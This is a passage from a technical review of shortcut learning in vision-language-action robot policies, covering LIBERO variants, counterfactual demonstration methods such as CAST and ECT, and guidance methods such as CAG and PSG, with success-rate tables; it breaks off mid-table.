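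Chen and colleagues got a similar result in a small experiment on a real robot. The robot had to pick up one of four objects, such as a can of coffee, and put it in a box. With 100 demonstrations in one layout, it succeeded in 1 of 50 trials with the objects and box in new positions. With 400 demonstrations in the same layout, it succeeded in 3 of 50. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 38 of 50, so the earlier failures were not due to too few demonstrations.

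### Old movements in altered scenes

Fei and colleagues tried adding variety to LIBERO automatically. They replayed the recorded actions from the original demonstrations in altered versions of the same scenes and kept the successful runs. The alterations were extra objects on the table, new textures, different lighting, a moved camera, image noise and reworded instructions. This produced over 20,000 demonstrations, which they used to further train the version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on all four suites.

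Because the actions are the old ones, all of these are nuisance changes. The researchers deliberately left out demonstrations with the target object in a new position, since they couldn't generate them reliably. The retrained model then took the LIBERO-Plus tests, with these success rates in percent:

| What the test changes | Before | After | Did the added data include this change? |
|---|---|---|---|
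| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | Yes |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | Extra objects only |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | No |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | Yes |
| Textures | 91.0 | 93.9 | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | Yes |
| All tests | 67.9 | 79.5 | |

The large gain for camera changes shows that varied data can remove a dependence on irrelevant details. But the gain is partly due to the test's similarity to the training data, since the camera angles in the two sets differed by only 5 degrees. The robot's starting pose, which the new data didn't vary, remains the biggest weakness.

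LIBERO-Goal is a better test of whether the model uses language, since its ten tasks share one scene. After retraining, success with a moved camera rose from 56.6% to 93.9%, but success with reworded instructions rose only from 47.6% to 55.1%. The researchers had collected 4,000 demonstrations for each of these two changes across the four suites. On LIBERO-Object, the retrained model completed every reworded task, but the original model could already do nearly all of those tasks with no instruction.

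When Fei and colleagues changed the target object and asked the original model for the butter, it went for the soup. They do not report repeating this test on the model trained on the altered scenes. There is little reason to expect that model to do better, because in every altered LIBERO-Object scene the arrangement of the main objects still goes with a single task. A policy that recognises the arrangement and ignores the text would fit the new data as well as it fit the old. The rewordings might even encourage a policy to ignore the text, because in those scenes a change in the text never calls for a different movement.

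### When variety separates the task from the scene

Large robot datasets are far more varied than LIBERO, but policies trained on them can have the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* describes three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate projects. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different projects in the collection.

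Those projects have little in common. Only 165 of the roughly 182,000 tasks in the collection appear in more than one sub-dataset. A policy can therefore recognise the project from the camera position or background and guess the task from what people usually did there.

The paper measures this with a simple model. Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large collections. Let u be something that matters for the action, such as the target object, and w something that doesn't, such as the camera position. Within each collection, u and w vary independently, but the two collections have no objects or camera positions in common. The camera position then reveals which collection a demonstration belongs to, and this provides exactly one bit of information about the object. Divided by the average entropy of u and w, the shared information is

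2I(u; w) / (H(u) + H(w)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and w within each of the two collections. With one object and one camera position per collection, C is 0 and the ratio is 1. With four equally likely objects and four camera positions in each, C is 8 bits and the ratio falls to one third.

In the second case, the camera position still provides one bit, but it now leaves four possible objects, so a policy needs another two bits from the instruction to identify the right one. Variety within a collection makes the instruction necessary, even though the policy may still choose only from the four objects recorded from that camera.

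The researchers also derive an upper limit on the ratio for collections that overlap. The limit reaches zero when the collections share all their objects and camera positions. As stated, it is too low because it ignores how often each combination occurs. Suppose both collections include the soup and the butter, and both use cameras A and B. In the first, 99% of demonstrations involve the soup and 99% use camera A. In the second, the same percentages apply to the butter and camera B. The formula gives a limit of zero, yet guessing "soup" for every picture from camera A would be right 98% of the time. A small amount of overlap may therefore leave most of the shortcut in place.

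The researchers built training sets from two collections of LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, each with its own range of camera positions and its own set of object positions. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of cameras within each collection, or moving the two ranges closer together, made the policies less likely to do the task that went with the camera position. More object positions and instructions per collection also helped π0 and MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, but not a policy that received no language. π0 took the shortcut when the collections were narrow, even though it had already trained on large robot datasets.

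More variety could also make matters worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own position, MiniVLA's success on new pairings fell to zero. A picture had previously narrowed the task to five possibilities, but now it identified the task, which made the instruction redundant. Real datasets can acquire such patterns by accident. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, people moved about in the background while the robot's tasks changed, so the background predicted the task.

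The same researchers then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two cameras. At first, each camera's demonstrations showed only one object and one instruction. When an instruction was paired with the other camera's view, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task demonstrated from that view. Adding demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, from both cameras raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Using an image generator instead to redraw every picture from the other camera's position raised success to 55% and only partly removed the shortcut.

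Like the LIBERO-Plus training, redrawing the pictures adds no new movements. But the redrawn pictures show both tasks from both cameras, so the agent can no longer identify the task from the camera view. In most of the LIBERO-Plus data, the agent can still identify the task from the arrangement of the objects.

The researchers say π0 succeeded on the third task because it learned to disregard the camera position. The new demonstrations also gave each view a second possible task, so π0 had to use the instruction to select between them. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

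## Whether counterfactual demonstrations reduce the reliance on habit

π0 stopped guessing the task from the camera position once it had also trained on a third task, recorded from both cameras. Other researchers have produced data of this kind on purpose. In a counterfactual demonstration, a familiar scene comes with a new instruction, or a familiar instruction comes with a new scene, and the expert has to act differently as a result.

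### Changing the instruction or changing the scene

In the kitchen with the mug and the bowl, every demonstration showed the mug chore. One way to add a counterfactual demonstration is to leave both objects where they are, ask for the bowl, and record the arm reaching for it. A policy that recognises the kitchen and always washes the mug no longer fits the data, so the new demonstration removes the scene shortcut. But it leaves the instruction shortcut, because the policy can learn one reaching motion for the word "mug" and another for "bowl" without looking for either object.

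The other way to construct a counterfactual demonstration is to keep the instruction "rinse the mug" and move the mug from the sink to the windowsill. A single memorised reach can't fit both demonstrations, so this removes the instruction shortcut. But if every instruction in the data is about the mug, the policy can look for the mug and ignore the text.

Using both constructions closes both gaps. Suppose the mug and the bowl can each stand on the left or the right, the user may ask for either, and all four cases are equally common:

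| | "Rinse the mug" | "Rinse the bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the left, bowl on the right | Reach left | Reach right |
| Mug on the right, bowl on the left | Reach right | Reach left |

The instruction alone or the arrangement alone gives an even chance of guessing the direction, but together they always determine it. A policy could still memorise the four cases separately, but the number of cases grows quickly with more objects and places.

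### New instructions for recorded drives

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, kept the scene and changed the instruction. They worked with recordings of mobile robots driving indoors and outdoors, where the view often predicts the movement because a robot in a hallway usually just drives along it. Their method, Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories, adds alternatives without any new driving:

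1. A program cuts each recorded drive into segments, mainly at the turns, and labels each segment with one of six simple commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
2. The researchers train a small network, the atomic policy, to produce a short movement from a camera image and a simple command. This is easy to learn because the commands come directly from the movements.
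3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, writes instructions that describe what the robot actually did. In a second pass, it discards those that disagree with the recorded turns.
4. The same model looks at the images from the start of each segment and proposes something else the robot could have done, along with the simple command that would begin it. If the robot turned left towards a door, for example, the model might propose "Move away from the door on the left", beginning with a right turn.
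5. The atomic policy turns that command into a movement, which becomes a new ending for the recorded drive, labelled with the new instruction.

The reasoning behind the simple commands uses the same mutual information as before. Let c be the simple command, v the view, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. Since the movement determines the command, the instruction can't reveal more about the command than about the movement:

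I(ℓ; a | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

If left, right and straight on are equally likely from a given view and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the instruction provides at least log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about the movement. This lower bound is zero if every proposed instruction begins with a left turn, or if the instructions are so vague that any of the three movements would satisfy them. The alternative instructions therefore have to differ in the movement they require as well as in their wording.

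Glossop and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model PaliGemma on the original and added examples to produce CounterfactualVLA. They tested it on real robots with 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen and common area, and an outdoor park. The main baseline was the same model trained on the same drives with the instructions from step 3, but without the counterfactual examples. They report an average success rate of 53%, which is 27 percentage points above the baseline, or about double.

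The paper also lists the result of every instruction, with five trials each. Adding these up gives the following numbers of successes:

| Policy | Go to an object (45 trials) | Move along or between things (45) | Move relative to an object (45) | All (135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterfactualVLA | 24 | 27 | 17 | 68 |
| Same model without counterfactual examples | 7 | 2 | 14 | 23 |
| Smaller network with counterfactual examples | 18 | 8 | 18 | 44 |
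| Vision-language model commanding the atomic policy | 7 | 8 | 11 | 26 |

These totals are 50% for CounterfactualVLA and 17% for the baseline, closer to a tripling. The paper doesn't explain why they differ from the averages it reports, but both sets of figures show a large gain. The smaller network also did better with counterfactual examples than the three-billion-parameter model did without them, which suggests that the data mattered more than model size.

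The method in the last row uses nearly the same components as CAST, but has the vision-language model choose commands while the robot drives. To explain its poor results, Glossop and colleagues point out that CAST can pick the moments in a recording where a sensible alternative exists, while a live planner has to decide at every step. A stronger competitor, CoNVOI, has a vision-language model choose a path and uses a laser scanner to fit it to the surroundings. In the two indoor settings, CoNVOI succeeded in 38 of 90 trials, compared with 51 for CounterfactualVLA.

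One pair of instructions, to pass a pillar on the left or on the right, goes against the trend. The baseline succeeded in all five trials on each side, while CounterfactualVLA succeeded in one of five on each side. A policy that ignored the instructions could not have succeeded on both sides, so the baseline must have used them here. Glossop and colleagues don't discuss this case, although it accounts for ten of the baseline's 23 successes.

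The robots in these tests navigate but don't handle objects. "Turn left" describes the same movement whatever is in view, but a command to grasp something requires a different movement for each object and position. Glossop and colleagues therefore expect other domains such as manipulation to take more effort. The robots also never drove the new endings, so the data contain no images of what they would have seen along the way.

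### New instructions for a robot arm

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tried new instructions in familiar scenes on a robot arm. They wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, each starting from the same arrangement as an original task. For 16 of these, they recorded about 150 demonstrations each with a scripted controller and fine-tuned π0.5 on various mixtures. The table compares the resulting success rates, in percent, with those of π0.5 before this training:

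| Tasks in the new training set | Tasks in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same 1 | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 1 original and 5 new | The 5 new | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 40 original and the same 5 new | The 5 new | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new | The same 16 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 40 original and 16 new | The 16 new | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The 90% success rate comes from nine successes in ten trials. It doesn't show whether the policy follows language, because a policy trained on a single task doesn't need its instruction, and Hou and Zhao themselves attribute the result to memorisation. The 28% rate comes from 14 successes in 50 trials. If the five tasks shared one scene, a policy that ignored the text could average up to 20%, so this is also weak evidence that the policy uses its instructions.

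Hou and Zhao explain the drop from 28% to 4% as dilution by the original tasks, most of which the policy can do from the scene alone. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because well over half of the demonstrations in the largest mixture were of new tasks. Training on that mixture also brought no general improvement, as success across all 59 new tasks went from 21.4% to 20.4%.

The run with 16 new tasks doesn't establish their conclusion that these models have a fundamental difficulty with varied instructions. The policy succeeded in 6% of trials on the same tasks it was trained on, so it may have failed to learn the movements, whether or not it could follow the instructions. Training on 16 tasks in 16 separate scenes, with demonstrations from the same scripted controller, would have shown whether language was the obstacle.

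Work by Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Encoded but Not in Control*, suggests that models that ignore an instruction probably haven't lost its words. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 went for a newly requested object in at most 13% of trials in LIBERO-Object scenes, but a simple classifier could identify that object almost perfectly from the models' internal representation of the instruction. The classifier result is modest because it reads the positions where the object's name was entered. Jiang and colleagues call for training in scenes where several behaviours are valid and the instruction determines which one is correct, but they don't test it.

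Image editing is an easier way to separate objects from scenes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* tested this with π0, which had trained on datasets where each object appeared in only one setting. The researchers swapped objects between the images so that each appeared in both settings. The tendency to do the wrong setting's task, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. The experiment did not focus on task success, so it shows that the habit weakened but not how often the robot then did the right thing.

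### The same instruction in a mirrored scene

Chen and colleagues, who corrected the LIBERO-PRO scores, kept the instruction and changed the scene, using a method they call Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). ECT takes an ordinary LIBERO demonstration and mirrors the positions of the objects on the table left to right, front to back, or both. In some scenes it also shifts objects sideways or forwards. It then transforms the path of the robot's hand in the same way.

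The robot's base stays where it was, so the arm has to bend differently to follow the new path and may fail. A controller therefore replays the path in the simulator, and ECT keeps only the runs that complete the task. ECT also records the displacement the hand achieved, which can differ from the reflected command.

ECT also changes how training uses these demonstrations. Let L(s, ℓ, a) be the ordinary imitation loss for scene s, instruction ℓ and movement a. Each update draws matched pairs and adds the losses of the two members:

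L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

The training loss is the sum of the losses on the original and its counterpart, with no extra penalty. Averaged over many updates, this sum pushes the network in the same direction as training on single examples drawn from an equal mixture of originals and counterparts. But each update includes two correct movements for the same instruction, so a change that ties the instruction to one movement immediately raises the loss on the other.

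To separate the effect of the added data from that of the pairing, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of π0.5 for the same number of steps, with 64 examples per update and a frozen language model. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO-PRO, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Swapped positions: Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Swapped positions: mean | New tasks: mean |
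|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36 | 21 |
| With mirrored and shifted demonstrations | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56 | 30 |
| With the same demonstrations in pairs | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 59 | 28 |

Success with swapped positions rises from 36% to 59%, and the added data account for about 20 of those 23 points. Success with ordinary positions stays above 92% on every suite. The swapped layouts in the test differed from the added ones. Even in the closest match, objects were an average of 6.4 centimetres from their positions in the added layout, several times the usual variation between trials of one task.

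On new tasks, the full method raises success from 21% to 28%, but pairing contributes nothing to this gain. A smaller effect is expected because these tests change the instruction, which ECT's pairs keep fixed. The gain also comes almost entirely from Object and Goal. On Spatial, new-task success stays at 22%, while the released π0.5, whose language model was also fine-tuned, reaches 53% without ECT. Freezing the language model seems to have lowered success on Spatial by more than ECT raised it anywhere.

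Results for GR00T-N1.7 were weaker. After training on ECT data from all four suites, its success rate with swapped positions rose from near zero to between 7% and 38%, but its success rate on new tasks stayed between 10% and 13% on three suites. The released models in this comparison had each been trained on a single suite, so training on more suites may explain part of the gain.

Practice on the original tasks did not have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues gave their π0.5 models a round of reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the usual tasks and receives a reward for success. The score of the model without ECT data changed by no more than four points on every counterfactual test. The ECT models kept most of their advantage when positions were swapped, though it shrank on Long.

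### Pairs that already exist, and pairs recorded by hand

The CALVIN benchmark made it possible to test pairing without creating any data. A simulated arm must carry out five instructions in a row at a table with a drawer, a slider, a switch and a button. The training data come from three tables with these fixtures in different places, so the same instruction already calls for different movements. The test uses a fourth table.

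With ordinary training, π0.5 succeeded on all five instructions 58% of the time. Pairing demonstrations of the same instruction from different tables raised this to 76%. The large gain comes from a modest improvement on each instruction. Success on the first instruction rose from 89.2% to 95.2%, and at those rates all five would succeed about 56% and 78% of the time.

Adding mirrored and shifted demonstrations produced 66% without pairing and 71% with it, both lower than pairing the original data. But the training budget was the same, so the model saw only about a quarter of the larger dataset, while it went through the original data one and a half times. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Pairing made a large difference by itself only in the CALVIN case, and repeating that experiment with several runs would show how reliable the result is.

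In the real-robot experiment with four objects and a box, 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts had worked far better than 400 in one. Chen and colleagues recorded the four layouts by hand, as mirror images of one another, and also tested pairing. These are the numbers of successful trials:

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
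| Familiar objects in new positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| A white coffee can, absent from training, in new positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| The coffee and Coke cans exchanged | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

For the last test, they trained separate ECT models without the layout that matched the exchange. The increase from 3 to 30 successes in new positions is far too large to be due to chance, but the further increase from 30 to 35 could easily be due to chance.

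The standard model's training data already contained one of the two constructions, different instructions in the same scene. All four objects stood on the table in every demonstration, and the instruction determined which one the arm picked up, so the model could not fit the data by using the scene alone. The robot succeeded every time in the original layout but almost always failed when the objects were moved, as one would expect if it had associated each name with a place. Adding three layouts supplied the other construction, the same instruction in different scenes. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to pairing every instruction with every scene, and it shows the largest gain.

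### When an added pair misleads or teaches nothing

In their first attempt on LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene from front to back, and the robot's ordinary success rate fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but the most prominent objects still appeared in similar parts of the image. The same instruction could therefore require either of two movements, and the policy had little information for choosing between them.

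Even if the two scenes had looked exactly alike, a policy choosing at random would have been right about half the time. The lower figure may mean that the policy chose again with each chunk of movement, so the arm wavered between the two. Mirroring left to right instead, or adding a shift, kept ordinary success between 93% and 97%.

The two demonstrations in a useful pair must therefore require different movements, the robot must be able to carry out both, and whatever changes between them must be visible enough to show which movement is right. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a benefit. In the same small runs on LIBERO-Object, the versions with clearly different scenes succeeded in fewer than 8% of trials with swapped positions. The 71% in the main comparison came only with training on all four suites.

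The pairs also have to vary what the robot should attend to. When Chen and colleagues gave a new destination in LIBERO-Spatial scenes, the released π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials, and the ECT model did so in 3 of 30. When they named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. In the training data, the same destination word refers to different places, but every LIBERO-Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so mirroring the table does not train the policy to use the object's name.

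The ECT model relies on habit less than the released π0.5, but still often does so. On the same 381 probes as before, the robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of cases with π0.5 and 47% with the ECT model, and it met the changed requirement, or came close, in 27% and 48% respectively. The two models also differ in whether their language model was fine-tuned, so ECT may not be responsible for the whole change. On LIBERO-Goal, familiar behaviour fell from 83% to 61%, but about a third of that decline was replaced by incoherent movement, which rose from 5% to 12.5%.

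None of these pairs changes the order of steps within a task, which was the habit behind ALFRED-L. A pair aimed at that habit could keep the same room and chore and vary only the end of the instruction. One instruction would end with putting the knife on the plate, and the other would add a walk back to the sink. The agent would have to use the text to decide whether to stop, because the image and its own history would be the same in both demonstrations until the knife was on the plate.

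*How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) takes a different approach, replacing short task labels with detailed descriptions of each demonstration. Its two benchmarks are MolmoSpaces and *RoboCasa365*, which simulates kitchens. With short labels, nearly all the policy's attention within the text went to the opening marker, but with descriptions of physical motion it spread to words such as "oven door", "push" and "inward". Success improved unevenly, by up to 13 points on MolmoSpaces picking tasks when the descriptions covered the scene's composition.

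A description of the motion can contain more information about the movement than a paraphrase does, so it may lead the policy to use the text. But it doesn't add a second valid task to a scene that has only one. A policy could learn to use the description for the details of a movement and still choose the task based on the kitchen.

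## Remedies that leave the demonstrations unchanged

Recording demonstrations of several different actions in the same scene is expensive, and large robot datasets that lack them already exist. Lian and colleagues call collecting more of these demonstrations the fundamental solution, but argue that a different training objective can make better use of existing data. Other researchers have changed how an agent processes its instructions, corrected its movements as it acts, or given the instruction to a separate planner.

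### Keeping the agent's place in the instructions

The boundary adherence score had shown that MOCA often attends to the wrong step-by-step instruction. Chiang and colleagues therefore gave MOCA a program counter, named after the part of a processor that stores which command comes next. The counter c starts at 0, and the agent updates it at each time step t:

c(t+1) = c(t) + σ(f(h(t)))

Here h(t) is the network's internal state, f is a learned linear function, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The counter can stay almost still while the agent walks to the sink and then rise by nearly 1 when it arrives. If word j belongs to instruction number pⱼ, counting from 0, the network multiplies its attention to that word by

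exp(−λ|pⱼ − c|)

The network learns λ, which controls how strictly the counter restricts attention. If λ is 2 and the counter is exactly at one instruction, words in that instruction keep their full weight and words in the neighbouring instructions keep about 14%.

The counter did not learn when to advance from imitating the expert's actions, and MOCA's success in seen rooms fell from 19.2% to 16.6%. Chiang and colleagues then added a loss for the squared difference between the counter and the number of the instruction the expert was following. This raised the attention version of the adherence score from 0.45 to 0.78, but success in seen rooms reached 19.5%, compared with the original 19.2%, and success in unseen rooms went from 3.8% to 3.9%. Each split has about 820 validation episodes, so these gains amount to two or three episodes in seen rooms and one in unseen rooms.

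When Chiang and colleagues supplied the correct counter values instead, attention was almost perfect but success in seen rooms dropped to 6.2%. They do not explain the drop. If the correct values follow the expert's timetable, an agent delayed by bumping into a table would move on to the next instruction before finishing the current one. Whatever the cause, attention to the right sentence was not what limited MOCA on ordinary tasks. A counter might be more useful for an extra instruction at the end, as in ALFRED-L's return walks, but the experiments included no unusual sequences.

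### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, trains one vision-language model in two ways at once. It adds 64 special tokens, called action queries, to the model's input and passes only the model's representation of these queries to the action network. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the input determines what the queries can contain:

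- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction, so the queries can draw only on the image.
- In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries, so the queries can draw on both.

Both branches learn to predict the expert's movement. The vision-only branch's prediction errors update only the action network, so they don't train the vision-language model to rely on the scene. After training, the robot uses only the full branch, so the method doesn't slow it down.

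The objective comes from a likelihood ratio. With v again standing for the view, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement,

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much more probable the movement becomes once the instruction is known. The right side measures how much more probable the instruction becomes once the movement is seen. If a mug chore and a bowl chore are equally common in a kitchen, a reach that clearly identifies the bowl chore scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

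Averaged over the demonstrations, the ratio that LangForce maximizes is the mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) between instruction and action given the scene. This is zero where each scene comes with only one instruction, so LangForce can only encourage a policy to use the instruction in scenes that the demonstrations already pair with more than one.

The term Lian and colleagues train on also differs from the one they derive. They replace p(ℓ | a, v) with the probability of the instruction's text in the vision-only branch, where the text follows the queries. Those queries receive only the image, so they contain no information about the expert's movement beyond what the image provides. Training also treats log p(ℓ | v) as a constant. As written, the term therefore rewards the model for predicting the instruction from the image, which Lian and colleagues warn can strengthen the shortcut.

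LangForce nevertheless improved results, so the explanation may be incomplete. On SimplerEnv's four tasks, the baseline succeeded in 55.2% of trials, the baseline with action queries in 57.5%, and the full method in 66.5%. A control that added an ordinary loss for predicting the instruction from the image reached only 56.9%. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points for putting a spoon on a towel to 25 for putting an eggplant in a basket. SimplerEnv measures success on ordinary requests in scenes that look different from the recordings, so the improvement could also come from better recognition of objects.

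The results on RoboCasa's 24 tasks, where average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%, are easier to compare with those of a policy that has no text:

| RoboCasa tasks | Without text | Baseline | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks that end with closing a door or drawer | 54.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| Four tasks that start with an object on a placemat | 32.5 | 38.0 | 48.0 |

In the first group, the policy without text did better than the baseline, so LangForce's gain there is weak evidence that it uses language more. The second group is more promising, because the policy without text did worst there and LangForce improved most.

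On a real robot, Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce delivered the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the baseline. The instruction determined the target, but the training data already included different instructions for that scene. None of these tests used a new instruction in a scene that had only one task during training.

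### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

*Counterfactual Action Guidance* (CAG), which *When Vision Overrides Language* introduces, was designed for that situation. Each time the robot plans a movement, it makes one prediction with the instruction, a_cond, and another without it, a_uncond. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

With ω = 1, this gives the ordinary prediction. Suppose the usual soup stands to the left of the gripper and the requested butter to the right. Without an instruction, the policy predicts a movement of 4 centimetres to the left, or −4. With the instruction, it predicts −1, so the words shift the movement 3 centimetres to the right, which is not enough to reverse it. With ω = 1.5, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, slightly towards the butter. With ω = 3, it is 5 centimetres to the right.

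If the instruction shifts the prediction by only 0.1 centimetres, the arm still moves 3.7 centimetres towards the soup even at ω = 3. Larger values of ω also magnify errors, and the researchers found that too much guidance made the robot clumsier. They set ω to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene.

There are two ways to get the prediction without language. The training-free version gives the same model a blank instruction, while the other trains a separate vision-only model on the same demonstrations. These are the average percentages of LIBERO-CF trials in which the robot completed the new task and the old one:

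| Model | No guidance: new / old | Blank instruction: new / old | Separate vision-only model: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 / 78.6 | 0.9 / 76.3 | 2.1 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 9.6 / 27.6 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 / 60.9 | 16.8 / 43.5 | 21.7 / 36.2 |

Guidance is much better at stopping a policy from doing the old task than at getting it to do the new one. With a separate vision-only model, OpenVLA-OFT's completion rate fell by 38 percentage points on the old task but rose by less than 2 points on the new one. π0.5 benefited more, and its gripper touched the requested object in 46.3% of trials, up from 30.8%. The researchers acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks.

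The vision-only model probably works better because it provides a cleaner reference. A blank instruction seems to disrupt π0's movements, so subtracting the resulting prediction removes some of that disruption along with the habit. In image generation, a common way to get both predictions is to train a single model with the text randomly removed. Training π0.5 this way lowered its success on new CF-Spatial tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance.

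In the real-robot tests, guidance with a separate vision-only model raised average success by 17.2 percentage points and the rate of choosing the right target by 9.4. The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations for four alternative tasks, such as taking the left cup instead of the middle one, while keeping 20 demonstrations of each usual task. Added up over the four tasks, the successes were:

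| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| 1 | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| 2 | 22/40 | 30/40 |

This is the most direct comparison between guidance and counterfactual demonstrations. Two counterfactual demonstrations per task without guidance did much better than guidance with none, and about as well as guidance with one. Combining the two remedies also worked well. Ten trials per task give only rough estimates, but two short recordings take little effort for an improvement of this size. Guidance also increases the time to plan each movement from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

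### When a stronger instruction strengthens the habit

CAG assumes that the instruction moves the arm in the right direction. This is reasonable if the robot is following the scene's usual task, but not if the instruction itself triggers a memorised movement. Zhang and colleagues cut pathways in π0.5 and showed that the route through the image and the direct route can move the arm to different places.

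Suppose someone has moved the soup to the right and put the butter where the soup was, on the left. Without an instruction, the policy predicts −2. The words "alphabet soup" add +1 through the image and −2 through the direct route, so the full prediction is −3. (Effects in a real network don't add up this simply.) CAG with ω = 1.5 gives −2 + 1.5 × (−1) = −3.5, which sends the arm further towards the butter.

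Zhang and colleagues observed this failure with the soup. Under CAG, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the moved soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21, and most of the other grasps landed on the butter in the soup's old place. CAG helped with the orange juice, however, so its effect depends on which of the two influences is stronger for a given object.

Their alternative, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), adjusts the two influences separately. Let u be the direction that the flow-matching network predicts at one of its small corrections. PSG computes u again with each route blocked in turn and subtracts the results from u, which gives the effect g of the object names on the main camera's image representation and the effect d of the direct route. It then uses

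ũ = u + αg − βd

with α = 5 and β = 1. In the example, this gives −3 + 5 × 1 − (−2) = 4, towards the soup. PSG needs no further training and no information about where the object is. The table compares success rates in percent for the released π0.5, CAG with a blank instruction, and PSG:

| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions, Object | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
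| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions, mean of Object, Goal and Spatial | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new tasks, mean of the same suites | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, mean of Spatial, Object and OOD | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary LIBERO | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

PSG's advantage is largest when an object has moved, because the two routes then conflict most clearly. On LIBERO-CF, where the objects stay in place and the request changes, the two methods complete about the same number of tasks. CAG also loses nine points on ordinary tasks, a serious drawback for a robot that mostly receives familiar requests.

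The rise from 16.6% to 40.8% is somewhat larger than should be expected on new cases, because Zhang and colleagues chose α and β using some of the same tasks and starting positions as in the test. In episodes where neither the task nor the starting position had been used to choose these values, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, which is still a large gain. Repeating the full test with different random noise gave nearly the same result.

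PSG works only if the policy already connects the object's name to the right part of the image. On π0, where that connection is weak, it produced 6 reaches to the moved object and no successes in 500 episodes. On π0.5, it added no reaches to the BBQ sauce when the sauce had swapped places with another object. Both results support Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because amplifying g should not help when g does not point towards the object.

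Retraining on counterfactual demonstrations appears to help more than PSG. On the same three LIBERO-PRO suites, Chen and colleagues' paired, mirrored demonstrations raised π0.5's mean success rate when positions were swapped from about 44% to 67%, a gain of 23 points, compared with 13 for PSG. The comparison is rough because the two groups started from different versions of π0.5. PSG is still useful when retraining is impractical, though it makes planning each movement take about 50% longer.

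### Planning from the instruction and acting separately

Agents can also avoid conflicts between instructions and learned habits by not passing the full instruction to the part that controls movement. Min and colleagues' FILM plans from the text alone, and its movement program receives only one subgoal at a time, such as (Mug, PickUp). FILM therefore can't choose its task by recognising the kitchen, and if someone moves the mug to the windowsill, its map should show the mug there. HLSM, the other map-based agent, similarly converts the instruction into high-level actions and passes them to a navigation network along with a 3D map.

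FILM's shortcut comes from its templates, which the researchers wrote by hand in less than 20 minutes. FILM has to treat any request outside ALFRED's seven task types as one of the seven, however clearly the user phrases it.

Planners that use large language models can remove this restriction. In *HELPER-X* (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes a short program that calls fixed skills such as go_to and pickup. For each request, the agent retrieves the three most similar examples from a memory of instructions and programs and shows them to GPT-4. If an action fails, a vision-language model describes the problem and GPT-4 revises the plan. The program format does not impose a fixed order, so a program can end with a walk to the sink or with a pickup.

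The paper lists these success rates on ALFRED's validation tasks, in percent:

| Agent | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 46.6 | 7.3 |
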